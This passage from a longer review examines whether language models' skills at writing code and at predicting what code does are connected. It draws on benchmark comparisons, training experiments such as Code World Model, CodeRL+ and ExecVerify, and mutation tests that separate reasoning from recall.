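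The team gives one hint about where in the range the figures lie, which is that on other models' code, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes got most of a program's outputs right but failed the problem because of a few. A result from Rahmani shows how much the marking rule matters. Code World Model predicted 91.4% of outputs correctly on HumanEval programs when given one input at a time. If its errors were independent, the same accuracy would give a score of about 54% under ReMind's rule.

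The rule also exaggerates the difference between the two benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench problems have twice as many tests, so scores would be lower there even if each output were equally hard to predict. Gao and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that models generalize poorly to complex code. But GPT-4o-mini's score fell 13 points between the benchmarks while its estimated accuracy per output rose. The other models' scores fell by more than 30 points, while their estimated accuracy per output fell by about 3. Reporting the share of individual outputs that each model predicted correctly would have avoided the problem without further testing.

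The remaining gap is small for the best models and uncertain for the others. At high effort, o1 predicted every tested output for 148 of its 152 HumanEval programs. On LiveCodeBench, even the optimistic estimates imply that 3 to 6% of predicted outputs are wrong for programs that the same model wrote correctly.

A model's mistakes in predicting what its own code does are evidence for two skills only if a model with one skill would make fewer, and there is no reason to expect such a model to make none. Rare errors add up over a long trace, and programmers working without a computer would also get some outputs wrong, even for programs they had just written.

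One of the mistakes looks more like a failure to follow the code than a slip in arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 had written a function that counts the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. The function correctly checks whether a number is above 10 before removing any minus sign to look at the digits. When the model predicted the result for a list that included −33, it removed the minus sign first, decided that −33 passed the check, and answered 4 instead of 3.

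Extra checking corrects many such errors. Gao and colleagues built a system in which a model traces a program and several rewritten versions of it, then compares the traces with a map of the program's possible branches. An ordinary analysis tool draws the map without running the code. With this system, o1 at high effort improved from 97.4% to 100% on its own HumanEval programs and from 64.0% to 80.8% on its own LiveCodeBench programs. The model could therefore work out more than its unaided scores suggested. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gained 22 points on HumanEval but only 5 on the harder LiveCodeBench programs. Some of these gains may come from extra computation, since the system called the model about five times per problem.

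### Why a model's own code is easier

Every model did best on its own code. DeepSeek-V3 did so by a wide margin, scoring 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs and 48.7% on those by o1 at low effort. All five programs for a problem passed the same tests, so knowing what the code is for should help equally with each, and the difference has to come from how the programs are written.

The rewriting control tests whether the cause is style. If DeepSeek-V3 has trouble with o1's way of writing code, it should do better after rewriting the program in its own style. On HumanEval, rewriting closed only 5 of the 33 points between DeepSeek-V3's score on its own code and its average on other code. On LiveCodeBench, it closed 7 of the 9 points. The other models gained 2 to 4 points. In one combination, GPT-4o-mini on DeepSeek-R1's HumanEval programs, the score fell from 51.3% to 47.4%.

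The control can't show exactly how much style matters. A model may change what a program does while rewriting it, which lowers its score even if it traces the new version perfectly. Rewriting also makes the model go over the code a second time, which might help regardless of style. Measuring that effect would have required the models to rewrite their own programs too.

DeepSeek-V3's large advantage on its own code also depends on the prompt. The figures above come from a general request to reason step by step, but Gao and colleagues also tried two more structured prompts. With Chain of Code, which has the model simulate the program statement by statement, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.1% on its own HumanEval programs and an average of 63.8% on the others. With the second prompt, which splits the run into parts and has the model revise its reasoning, it scored 68.4% on its own programs and 68.8% on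 the others. An advantage that shrinks from 33 points to nothing when the prompt changes is poor evidence of a lasting difference in what the model understands, so a tester should try several prompts before reporting such a difference.

### Predicting what wrong programs do

The bottom row of the two-by-two table is more informative, because the purpose of the code no longer reveals the answer. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this row with versions of Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder that are now outdated. The models wrote programs for HumanEval, for 130 LeetCode interview problems, and for a set of tasks that use Python libraries. To keep only plausible mistakes, the team dropped programs that failed in obvious ways. For example, a wrong HumanEval program had to pass at least 10% of the tests, and a wrong LeetCode program had to finish in time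 without crashing. The team called the remaining wrong programs counterfeits. It made 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs each, with five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem.

The models did three things with these programs: judge whether they were correct, predict their outputs, and repair them.

When judging whether programs were correct, Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their mistakes were accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and showed no bias toward accepting or rejecting programs. A wrong verdict doesn't show that a model failed to follow the code, because the model may have misunderstood the description of what the code should do.

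The prediction task comes closer to that. Gu and colleagues left out the description and excluded programs that needed long runs or difficult arithmetic. The prompt told the models to give the real output even if the function was wrong, and included the example of a function named add_one that adds 2. Models did much better on inputs for which a counterfeit happens to return the intended output than on inputs for which it doesn't. On the second group, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would return, in some cases more often than the real one. GPT-4 did this less.

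This comparison is stronger than one between correct and wrong programs, because both groups of inputs go through the same kind of faulty code. But mistakes tend to show on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, which might be harder to trace in any program. Asking the model to predict what correct programs do on the same inputs would check for that.

GPT-4's written reasoning shows that a model can follow what a program is meant to do instead of what its code says to do. One function, named correct_bracketing, should check that brackets match, but its first lines return False if the text contains any closing bracket. For the input "()", GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket but reasoned that the condition did not apply because the bracket came after an opening one. That rule makes sense for matching brackets, but it isn't in the code. In another case, GPT-4 took a shortcut from the programmer's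 comments. Removing the description is not enough, so step 3 also removes the comments and renames the function.

In the repair task, a model was told only that its program was wrong, not which test it had failed. The paper compared the model's repair success rate with its usual rate of solving the same problem from scratch. In the best case, DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, repair succeeded more often than starting again on 35 of 81 problems, and the share was smaller in every other case. Seeing the wrong program usually hindered the model, although it should have helped a model that understood the mistake.

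Gu and colleagues also compared writing and prediction problem by problem, and found that models were only slightly better at predicting the outputs of programs for problems they usually solved. This gives only limited support for two skills, because the team had already removed the programs that were hardest to run, and a correlation is harder to detect when there is less variation.

Unlike ReMind, the study found no sign that models handle their own programs differently from other models' programs. Its open models answered prediction questions without written reasoning, because reasoning had not helped them. The two studies used different models and different prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

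### Misreadings and newer models

A wrong program is a less useful test item if the model misread the description. Suppose the model misread it as saying that the total should reset at 10. Its program follows that reading, so the model can predict [0, 1] for the input [10, 1] without following any code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) gives a reason to expect such cases. When models wrote their own tests, including the expected outputs, their programs passed up to 40% more often than on the real tests. The advantage was at most 5% when the models chose only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, so the models' wrong expected outputs seem to match what their wrong programs produce.

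A tester can deal with this by also asking the model, in a separate session, what the output should be according to the description alone. If that answer matches what the faulty program returns, the item can't show whether the model followed the code, and the tester should drop it.

Newer models still make some of the errors that Gu and colleagues found in 2024. GPT-4 sometimes spotted a mistake and then excused it, for instance by assuming that capital letters would never occur. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on finding bugs such as memory errors, and in 27% of the misses, the model had spotted the bug and then excused it. Models also make the opposite error of finding fault with correct code. In *ExeCRE*, Dong (2026) reports that a common self-correction method with GPT-5.2 gave misleading feedback on correct LiveCodeBench solutions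 in 113.2 cases on average.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the full two-by-two table. Cai, Liu and colleagues gave three models the faulty functions for 832 real Java bugs, together with the tests that fail because of them. Each model predicted which lines of the faulty code the tests run, wrote a patch, and predicted which lines the tests run in the patched code. The score for each prediction is F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted lines that ran and R is the share of executed lines that the model predicted. A perfect prediction scores 1.

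| Model | Faulty code, patch passed | Faulty code, patch failed | Own patched code, passed | Own patched code, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

(Patches that would not compile or ran out of time are left out, since the lines they run can't be recorded.)

All three models predicted how their patched code would run better when the patch succeeded than when it failed. Part of the reason is that some bugs are in harder code, since the models also did worse on the original faulty code when their patch later failed. But this gap is about twice as large for the patched code. That could be because models predict the path they meant the run to take, or because failed patches send the run through more complicated branches. Of the 44 poor predictions that the team examined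 by hand, 39 involved branches.

Predicting which lines would run may also have helped the models write better patches. Cai and colleagues gave them the same functions and failing tests, but asked for new tests with each patch instead of the executed lines. With these prompts, 46.5% of GPT-5's patches passed, compared with 55.9% when it predicted the lines. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 37.3% and 48.4%. For Claude, the difference was under 2 points, which could be chance. Working out which lines run could show a model where the fault is, but writing new tests could also have distracted it. A third set of prompts that included the failing tests and asked only for a patch would have distinguished these explanations.

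## Training one skill and measuring the other

Finished models differ in size, data and much else, so comparing their scores can't show whether learning one skill improves the other. A training experiment can, because it compares copies of one model, and any difference too large to be noise comes from the training. For a fair comparison, a copy that doesn't practice predicting what code does should get an equal amount of ordinary training.

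A finding that the copy trained on prediction writes code no better than the other copy is informative only if the training improved prediction and the code-writing test was precise enough to detect an improvement. Several published experiments fail one of these conditions.

### Traces and pull requests

Meta ran an experiment of this kind while developing Code World Model, as *CWM* reports. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained four copies of it on another trillion tokens each, a stage called mid-training. The first copy got none of the three kinds of data being tested. The second copy's data included GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The third copy's data added execution traces of Python programs, and the fourth's also added records of AI agents working on software projects. A model trained on traces is given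 a program and learns to predict the record of its run, which lists each line executed and the variables that changed.

| Added data | Output prediction, CRUXEval | Input prediction, CRUXEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests, traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces, agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

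The results of the first two additions resemble a double dissociation. Adding pull requests raised the SWE-bench score by 4.0 points but barely changed output prediction. Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points and had little effect on SWE-bench.

The gain from traces is more certain than the gain from pull requests. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n problems, the standard error of the difference is about √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). This is about 2.3 points on both CRUXEval (800 problems) and SWE-bench Verified (500 problems), so the gain from traces on CRUXEval is about 12 standard errors, while the gain from pull requests on SWE-bench Verified is only about 1.7. If pull requests had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven. The formula probably overstates the error somewhat, because both copies answered the same problems, but it also leaves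 out chance differences between training runs.

The unchanged SWE-bench score is weak evidence too. The 95% interval for the effect of traces on it runs from −5.0 to 4.6 points, so traces could have helped as much as pull requests appear to have done. A more sensitive measure suggests that they didn't. Meta also recorded how improbable the text of correct SWE-bench patches was under each copy of the model (lower is better). Pull requests lowered this figure from 0.64 to 0.55, and traces lowered it only slightly further, to 0.54. Meta took this measurement straight after mid-training, as it did with CRUXEval, but measured the SWE-bench scores after a further round of fine-tuning. However, the measure doesn't directly test whether a model can write a correct patch.

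No copy was trained on traces without pull requests, so the experiment lacks the comparison that would rule out a single ability. One ability could explain the whole table if it grew with each addition, but SWE-bench scores rose only with the first and third increases and output prediction scores only with the second. That explanation is contrived, but a copy trained on traces alone could have refuted it by predicting output better and writing code worse than the copy trained on pull requests, for example by scoring 74% on output prediction and 15% on SWE-bench.

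The agent records gave the fourth copy practice at a kind of execution prediction as well as at repair. They include what the computer returned after each command, and Meta trained the model to predict about half of those responses. So although SWE-bench rose by 3.7 points and output prediction by only 0.6, this is not clearly another case of synthesis improving alone.

SWE-bench is also an indirect test of synthesis, because a model has to find the right file in a large project and use tools correctly before its understanding of a loop matters. Training on traces could have made the model better at writing short functions without changing its SWE-bench score.

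### Plain-language explanations of traces

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, also from Meta, includes tests of short functions. The team recorded traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest programs. It used Qwen3-32B to rewrite the traces as explanations in ordinary language, and discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output. It then fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, once with the explanations and once without. Both versions of each model got the same amount of training, which also included worked solutions to math and coding problems.

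| Test | 7B without | 7B with | 3B without | 3B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction, CRUXEval | 48.5% | 75.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Input prediction, CRUXEval | 46.9% | 50.5% | 36.1% | 44.5% |
| Synthesis, MBPP | 63.4% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Synthesis, HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Synthesis, LiveCodeBench | 41.4% | 41.3% | 19.5% | 20.3% |
| School math problems, GSM8K | 84.2% | 82.6% | 74.8% | 72.9% |

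Output prediction rose by 27 and 30.5 points, while all six synthesis scores changed by less than one point. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so by itself it could miss a gain of several points, but six changes this close to zero make a large gain unlikely. The synthesis scores were also far from their maximum, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the result.

This result is a clearer single dissociation than Meta's first experiment gave, and it agrees with the Google team's 2021 finding that fine-tuning on execution barely changed synthesis. But the explanations may still have helped the models write code slightly better. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the explanations replaced other examples, including some coding solutions. The models wrote code equally well after less practice at it, so a small benefit from the explanations may have offset the lost practice.

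### Learning what code does or how to answer

A 27-point gain might mean that a model has learned what each statement does, or how to answer a certain kind of question. The training examples shown in the paper present a function followed by an unfinished check, such as "assert f([4, 9, 6]) == ??". CRUXEval's output questions have the same form, so the models trained on explanations had been trained on a huge number of questions in the test's format.

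A later stage of the experiment helps to separate the two. The team gave both versions of each model reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The task was to predict what contest programs print, so both versions now had practice with the questions. On LiveCodeBench programs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with explanations scored 79.7%, and the one trained without them scored 75.7%. For the smaller model, the scores were 66.4% and 57.1%. The models had therefore learned something from the explanations that they did not learn from practice with the questions. But the 4-point lead is far smaller than the 27-point lead on CRUXEval, so much of the CRUXEval gain may have come from learning how to answer, although the two tests also used different programs.

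The gain doesn't look like a general improvement in calculation, since both models did slightly worse on school math problems. In the traces that the full-size Code World Model wrote for CRUXEval programs, 96.9% of the recorded states were exactly right. It predicted the correct output for 87.7% of the programs when it wrote out the whole trace, but for only 58.1% when it had to go straight to the returned value in the same format. Much of what it learned may therefore be a procedure for stepping through code in writing, which would help little with synthesis unless the model also carried it out while writing a program.

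Trace training gave no clear advantage in predicting whether a program ever stops, which is another question about runtime behavior. Meta's team tested this on 230 Python programs, half of which can run forever. Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from Alibaba, both scored about 94% with thinking. Without it, Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B 49%, while always answering "it stops" would have scored 50%. The two models differ in much besides traces, so this is only a hint that the skill is narrow.

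Input prediction gives stronger evidence. In Meta's first experiment, training on traces raised input prediction scores by 5.7 points and output prediction scores by 29.3. Training on explanations raised input prediction scores by 3.6 points in the larger Qwen model and 8.4 in the smaller. A model that had learned what statements do should also be better at working backwards from an output to an input. However, input prediction also requires a search, as synthesis does. The gains shrink as the task gets further from the training material, from predicting outputs to predicting inputs to writing whole programs, as the "common elements" theory of human learning would predict.

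Training can even affect one kind of execution prediction without affecting another. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning about inputs and outputs, then trained it with reinforcement learning. In the second step, the model predicted a program's output and answered up to ten questions drawn from the trace of the run. The questions were about which statement runs next or about a variable's value and type. The reward was 1 point for the right output plus the share of questions answered correctly, so a right output with six of ten questions correct earned 1.6.

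The team then trained versions that answered both kinds of question, but rewarded them for only one. The table compares their results on REval and CRUXEval with those of a version rewarded only for predicting outputs and inputs.

| Rewarded questions about the run | Variable values | Next statement | Output, CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 51.4% | 83.5% |
| Next statement | 68.8% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
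| Variables | 75.7% | 54.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 74.5% | 73.0% | 85.6% |

The model rewarded for predicting next statements became much better at that, and the model rewarded for predicting variables became better at variables. Each outperformed the other on its own task, which is a double dissociation. A difference in format can't explain this, because both models answered the same questions during training. If separate training gains prove separate skills, then following the values in a run and following its path are also two skills. If execution prediction can be split this easily, it is less surprising that training can improve it without improving synthesis.

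### Does practice at writing improve prediction?

If the two skills are connected, practice at writing code should also help a model predict what code does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, appear to have found a large effect. They fine-tuned three base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, training one version of each only on examples of writing code from a description. After this training, Google's Gemma 2 improved from 41.5% to 60.1% on CRUXEval output prediction.

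The 60.1% is the best of three results for Gemma 2. It comes from LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A smaller LoRA setting gave 51.9%, and training all the parameters gave 55.6%. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder each improved in all three settings, by 6.8 to 19.7 points.

Practice at prediction itself may explain these gains. The paper labels the training for these versions as code generation only, but an appendix describes further fine-tuning specifically for reasoning tasks, and the list of training data includes 32,400 reasoning samples. If the models were trained on those samples before being tested on CRUXEval, they had practiced the tested skill. Alternatively, base models may lose points for how they answer, and almost any fine-tuning may partly fix this.

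The synthesis scores also count against transfer. When the team trained all of Gemma 2's parameters, output prediction rose by 14 points, but the model's MBPP score fell from 63.7% to 61.4% and its score on easy LiveCodeBench problems fell from 32.8% to 12.6%. The gain in prediction therefore can't have come from better code writing.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied whether traces help models learn to repair and write code, and concluded that they help little. But in most of these runs the trace was part of the prompt, so the models didn't have to predict it, and their output prediction hardly improved. DeepSeek-Coder scored 56.6% on output prediction after training on repairs without traces, and between 54.2% and 58.1% after training with them. These runs therefore can't show whether better prediction would improve code writing.

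Further runs in the appendix, in which the models had to write an explanation of the trace, are more favorable to a connection between the two skills. With all parameters trained, the three models did better on easy LiveCodeBench problems than their counterparts without traces in all six comparisons, by 3 to 20 points. But fine-tuning had left each counterpart below its own base model, so they were a low standard. Gemma 2 also got worse at output prediction in these runs, so its gain in writing code must have another cause.

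*CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because it tests several models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In the next table, the writing score is the average score on HumanEval, a set of LeetCode problems and LiveCodeBench, and the prediction score is the score on LiveCodeBench's output prediction task.

| Model | Further training | Writing | Prediction |
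|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| GRPO | Writing, with rewards for passing tests | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Writing, with rewards for passing tests | 60.3% | 69.5% |
| OCR-Qwen | Writing, by imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 57.7% | 44.1% |
| OlympicCoder | Writing, by imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 68.5% |
| CodeReasoner | Prediction | 57.7% | 78.5% |
| CodeRL+ | Both | 63.7% | 85.0% |

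Training with rewards for passing tests improved some models' prediction by 5 to 9 points although they never practiced it, which is some of the best evidence that the skills are connected. The effect is inconsistent, however. The same method lowered Llama 3.1's prediction score from 40.7% to 26.9%, while its average writing score stayed at 30.9%. OCR-Qwen and OlympicCoder both learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on coding problems, yet one lost 17 points at prediction and the other gained 8. When prediction does improve, it may be partly because the models learned to write out more careful reasoning, which would help with many tasks.

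CodeReasoner and the GRPO model provide the comparison missing from Meta's experiment. They started from the same model, and after training CodeReasoner was 12.5 points better at predicting what code does, while the GRPO model was 3.2 points better at writing it. This has the form of a double dissociation, which a single ability can't produce. The evidence from writing is weaker, because the difference comes almost entirely from the LeetCode problems, where the GRPO model scored 60.0% and CodeReasoner 50.0%. On HumanEval, CodeReasoner was slightly ahead.

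### Practicing both together

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that the two skills are connected. CodeRL+ does better than the GRPO model at both tasks, despite training on fewer writing exercises.

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for each problem, eight in this study. A program that passes every test earns 1 and any other program earns 0. Training then makes each program more or less likely according to its advantage, A = (R − m)/s, where R is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two programs pass, each has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six that fail has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem.

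In about 40% of the exercises in CodeRL+, the model gets a program that it wrote and that failed its tests, along with an input, and has to give the final value of each variable. The reward is the share of variables it gets right. The GRPO model trained for the same number of steps, all on writing code.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and other kinds of reinforcement learning. The next table gives the average writing scores.

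| Model and method | Before training | Writing only | Writing and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, GRPO | 57.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, PPO | 57.8% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, REINFORCE++ | 57.8% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, GRPO | 33.5% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 30.9% | 30.9% | 42.1% |

Adding execution exercises helped in all five comparisons, by 2.8 to 11.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But in the last four rows, training on writing alone left the model no better than before, so something had gone wrong with the control. Execution exercises may have helped there because they give partial credit, which lets a weak model keep learning even when all eight of its programs fail. Llama 3.1 fits this explanation. Its writing improved by 11.2 points over the original model, while its prediction rose only from 40.7% to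 40.9%, too little to explain the gain in writing.

Training on writing worked as intended only in the first row, where the extra gain was 2.8 points, or about six of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Even that gain may not come from learning about execution. The exercises also made the model review its own faulty programs, which could teach it to avoid similar faults. A control could show the model the same programs and ask something that requires no tracing, such as which variables each line mentions. Jiang and colleagues did test three simpler versions of their method, and all three did worse than the full method. One used successful programs as well as failed ones, one used exercises prepared before training, and one asked only for outputs.

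Tang and colleagues trained each version of their model on prediction first, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning on writing code. The prediction scores below are from before the reinforcement learning, and the writing score, an average of nine results, is from after it.

| Practice before the writing stage | Output, CRUXEval | Next statement | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
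| Outputs and inputs | 83.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| Outputs, inputs and steps of the run | 85.6% | 73.0% | 57.1% |

The second and third rows make a fairer comparison than the first, since both models learned from 30,000 imitation examples and 30,000 reinforcement learning exercises. The model that also answered questions about the steps scored 2.2 points higher at writing code and was ahead on seven of the nine results. Measured from the first row, practice at prediction added 3.2 points to writing, but the model in that row skipped the first stage and so had less training overall.

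The two increases suggest that the kind of prediction matters. Practice at predicting outputs and inputs raised output prediction by 22.5 points and writing by only 1.0. Practice with questions about the steps hardly changed output prediction, but it raised next-statement prediction by 21.6 points and writing by 2.2. Following a program's steps may therefore be more closely related to writing code than predicting its output is. That would also fit the results for CodeRL+, where asking for every variable worked better than asking for outputs alone. This is still a hypothesis to test, because the differences are only one or two points and come from single training runs.

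### Predicting on purpose

The question so far has been whether transfer is automatic, meaning that practice at prediction improves a model's first attempt at a program with no extra step. A model can also use prediction deliberately, by writing a program, working out what it returns on an example, and changing the program if the result is wrong.

Models don't seem to do enough of this unprompted. The contest problems in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* come with example inputs and their correct outputs, which the model can see while it writes. Even so, with a single attempt per problem, Qwen3-32B wrote programs that passed these examples on only 56.3% of the problems in one set. With ten attempts, it passed on 79.0%, so it was often able to write a program that fit the examples.

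The team trained Code World Model by reinforcement learning to solve contest problems and predict outputs, with prediction making up about 15% of the exercises. The model became much better at self-execution, correctly predicting 80.2% and 86.5% of outputs on its own solutions to two sets of problems, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the released version. A version trained only on prediction was slightly more accurate, at 85.0% and 88.6%.

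To use this skill, the model wrote several solutions to a problem, predicted what each would print on the example tests without seeing the correct outputs, and submitted the one with the most correct predictions. This raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points over a single attempt, and it also beat submitting the shortest answer. When the team left the example tests out of the problem descriptions, the model solved fewer problems, but choosing by predicted outputs recovered much of the loss.

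In a second procedure, the model wrote one solution, predicted its outputs on the example tests, compared them with the correct ones, and either submitted the solution or rewrote it. It could do this up to nine times. The team trained one version of Code World Model to write, predict and repair, and another only to solve contest problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in one set.

| Model | First attempt | After checking and repair |
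|---|---|---|
| Code World Model, trained only to solve problems | 60.8% | – |
| Code World Model, trained to write, predict and repair | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| Code World Model, as released | 49.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.7% | 34.1% |

The trained model repaired 10.4% of its solutions and broke 5.0%, ending 2.4 points above the model trained only to solve problems. The same procedure hurt the two models that had not trained for it. The team judged from their answers that they had trouble predicting the outputs and ignored the feedback. A wrong prediction can also make a correct program look faulty, so a model that predicts poorly may rewrite code that was already right. Using predictions deliberately therefore depends on predicting accurately and on practice at acting on the predictions.

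These gains don't require the two skills to have anything in common. Real outputs from running the code are better feedback than predicted ones, and with them the model solved 65.3% of the problems. A separate model can also make the predictions. The version of Code World Model trained only on prediction correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and choosing among those solutions by its predictions worked nearly as well as running them.

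First attempts are the better test of a connection between the two skills, and on those the model that had also practiced prediction scored 3 points lower, 57.8% against 60.8%. With 282 problems, that difference could be noise, but the result shows no sign of automatic transfer. CodeRL+ also mixed prediction with writing, and it improved first attempts. One difference is that Meta's team used correct programs and asked only for their outputs, while CodeRL+ used the model's own failed programs and asked for the values of variables. Meta's model is also four times as large as the largest in the CodeRL+ study and had already learned from a vast number of traces, so it may have had less to gain from more practice.

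## Ruling out recall: altered programs, altered languages and internal states

A model can pass either task by recognizing a familiar program. It can write a binary search by reproducing one of the many it saw in training, and it can predict what a binary search returns by ignoring the code and saying where in the list the item is. Such answers count as successes both in comparisons of scores and in training experiments. Recall can make writing and predicting look like one skill if the same exposure helps with both tasks, or like two if a model has memorized a program but has never seen its outputs.

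To find out whether a model uses a program's meaning, a tester can change the program, change the rules of the language, or examine what happens inside the model while it works.

### Changing the program

Suppose line 7 of the running-total function sets the total back to 1 instead of 0. For the input [4, 9, 6], the total reaches 4, then 13, is reset to 1, and then reaches 7, so the function returns [4, 1, 7]. A model that answers from the usual exercise it recognizes will still give [4, 0, 6]. Wrong programs that models write themselves can reveal the same error, but a deliberate change gives the tester two programs that differ in only one place.

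Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, automatically paired programs with altered versions. For each program and input, they tried every possible change to a single operator, keyword or number. They discarded altered programs that crashed or returned the same output as the original. From the rest, they kept the one that executed the set of lines most similar to the original's, so that the change would not make the program much easier or harder to follow. In CoRE, by contrast, all versions of a program do the same thing.

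The team applied the method to two sets of list-processing programs. GPT-4o wrote one set, which has 112 common functions such as sorts and searches. The other has 100 programs that the team sampled at random from a small special-purpose language and translated into Python. That language allows so many programs that a model is unlikely to have seen any of the sampled ones.

Ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025 then predicted outputs, and the table shows six of them. "Reverted" is how often a model, given the changed version of a common function, answered with the original's output. It excludes functions that return True or False, because every wrong answer on those would count as reverting.

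| Model | Common, original | Common, changed | Reverted | Sampled, original | Sampled, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
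| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder, the oldest model in the table, scored 91.7% on common functions but lost 54 points when one thing in each function was changed, and most of its wrong answers were what the original function would have returned. Changing the sampled programs, which serve as a control, made almost no difference to any model's score, so the changes themselves did not make programs harder to follow. The older models must have gotten many of their right answers on common functions by recognizing the functions.

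Recognition mattered more for longer functions. On common functions of about 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder did 80 points worse on the changed versions and reverted 77% of the time. Variable names may explain some of this. The sampled programs use names like a1 and v1, but GPT-4o used meaningful ones. These stay the same when an operator changes, so they suggest the wrong answer.

The three newest models in the table hardly reverted. Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier models behaved like pattern matchers and that the latest ones generalize well. The newest models think at length before answering, which probably helped, but this can't be the whole explanation because the older models also wrote out their reasoning. Newer training data is also an unlikely cause for o3-mini, because its data ends in about October 2023, as GPT-4o's does.

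A second experiment tested whether models can tell the two versions apart. A model saw both programs, without being told that one was a changed copy, and had to choose the one it was more confident about and predict its output. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. With the sampled programs, models chose the original about half the time. With common functions, they chose it 79% to 99% of the time. Even o3-mini chose it 97.4% of the time, although it could predict the changed version's output just as well. A model can therefore recognize a familiar program without relying on that recognition to predict its output.

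Yang and colleagues' results suggest that testers can't rule out recall just by using problems published after a model's training data ends, as they often do. New problems often have solutions made of familiar parts. On contest solutions from after the cutoff, GPT-4o scored 89.4% on the originals and 79.6% on the changed versions. That gap is not much smaller than the one on older solutions (91.2% and 77.9%).

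These experiments cover only prediction. The equivalent test for writing is to change the description slightly, so that the familiar program no longer fits it. Google's 2021 model failed a natural test of this kind when it wrote a program that returned the largest digit instead of the largest number that the digits can form. A tester who changes only the programs will learn how much prediction depends on recall, but not how much writing does, and so can't compare the two.

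### Changing the language

A change to the language itself affects both tasks. Imagine a language identical to Python except that a plus sign between two values subtracts and a minus sign adds. In this language, line 5 of the running-total function, "total = total + n", subtracts n from the total. For the input [4, 9, 6], the total is −4, −13, then −19. It never goes above 10, so the function never resets it.

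| Task | Answer under the new rule | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the function returns for [4, 9, 6] | [−4, −13, −19] | [4, 0, 6] |
| Write line 5 so that the function keeps a running total | total = total - n | total = total + n |

This design helps test whether writing code and predicting what it does are one skill or two, because both tasks depend on the same stated rule. A model may have had far more practice writing a given operation in ordinary Python than predicting its results, but it has had little practice doing either under the new rule. The tester can also measure how much the new rule lowers each model's score on each task. If a model can apply the rule when predicting but not when writing, or the reverse, the two tasks require at least partly different skills.

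A model could get around the altered language by writing an ordinary Python program and then swapping every plus and minus sign, without considering what the program does when it runs. It could likewise translate a given program back into Python before predicting its output. Equal drops on the two tasks are also weak evidence for one skill, because a model that ignores the new rule will fail at both. The tester has to check separately that the model has understood the rule.

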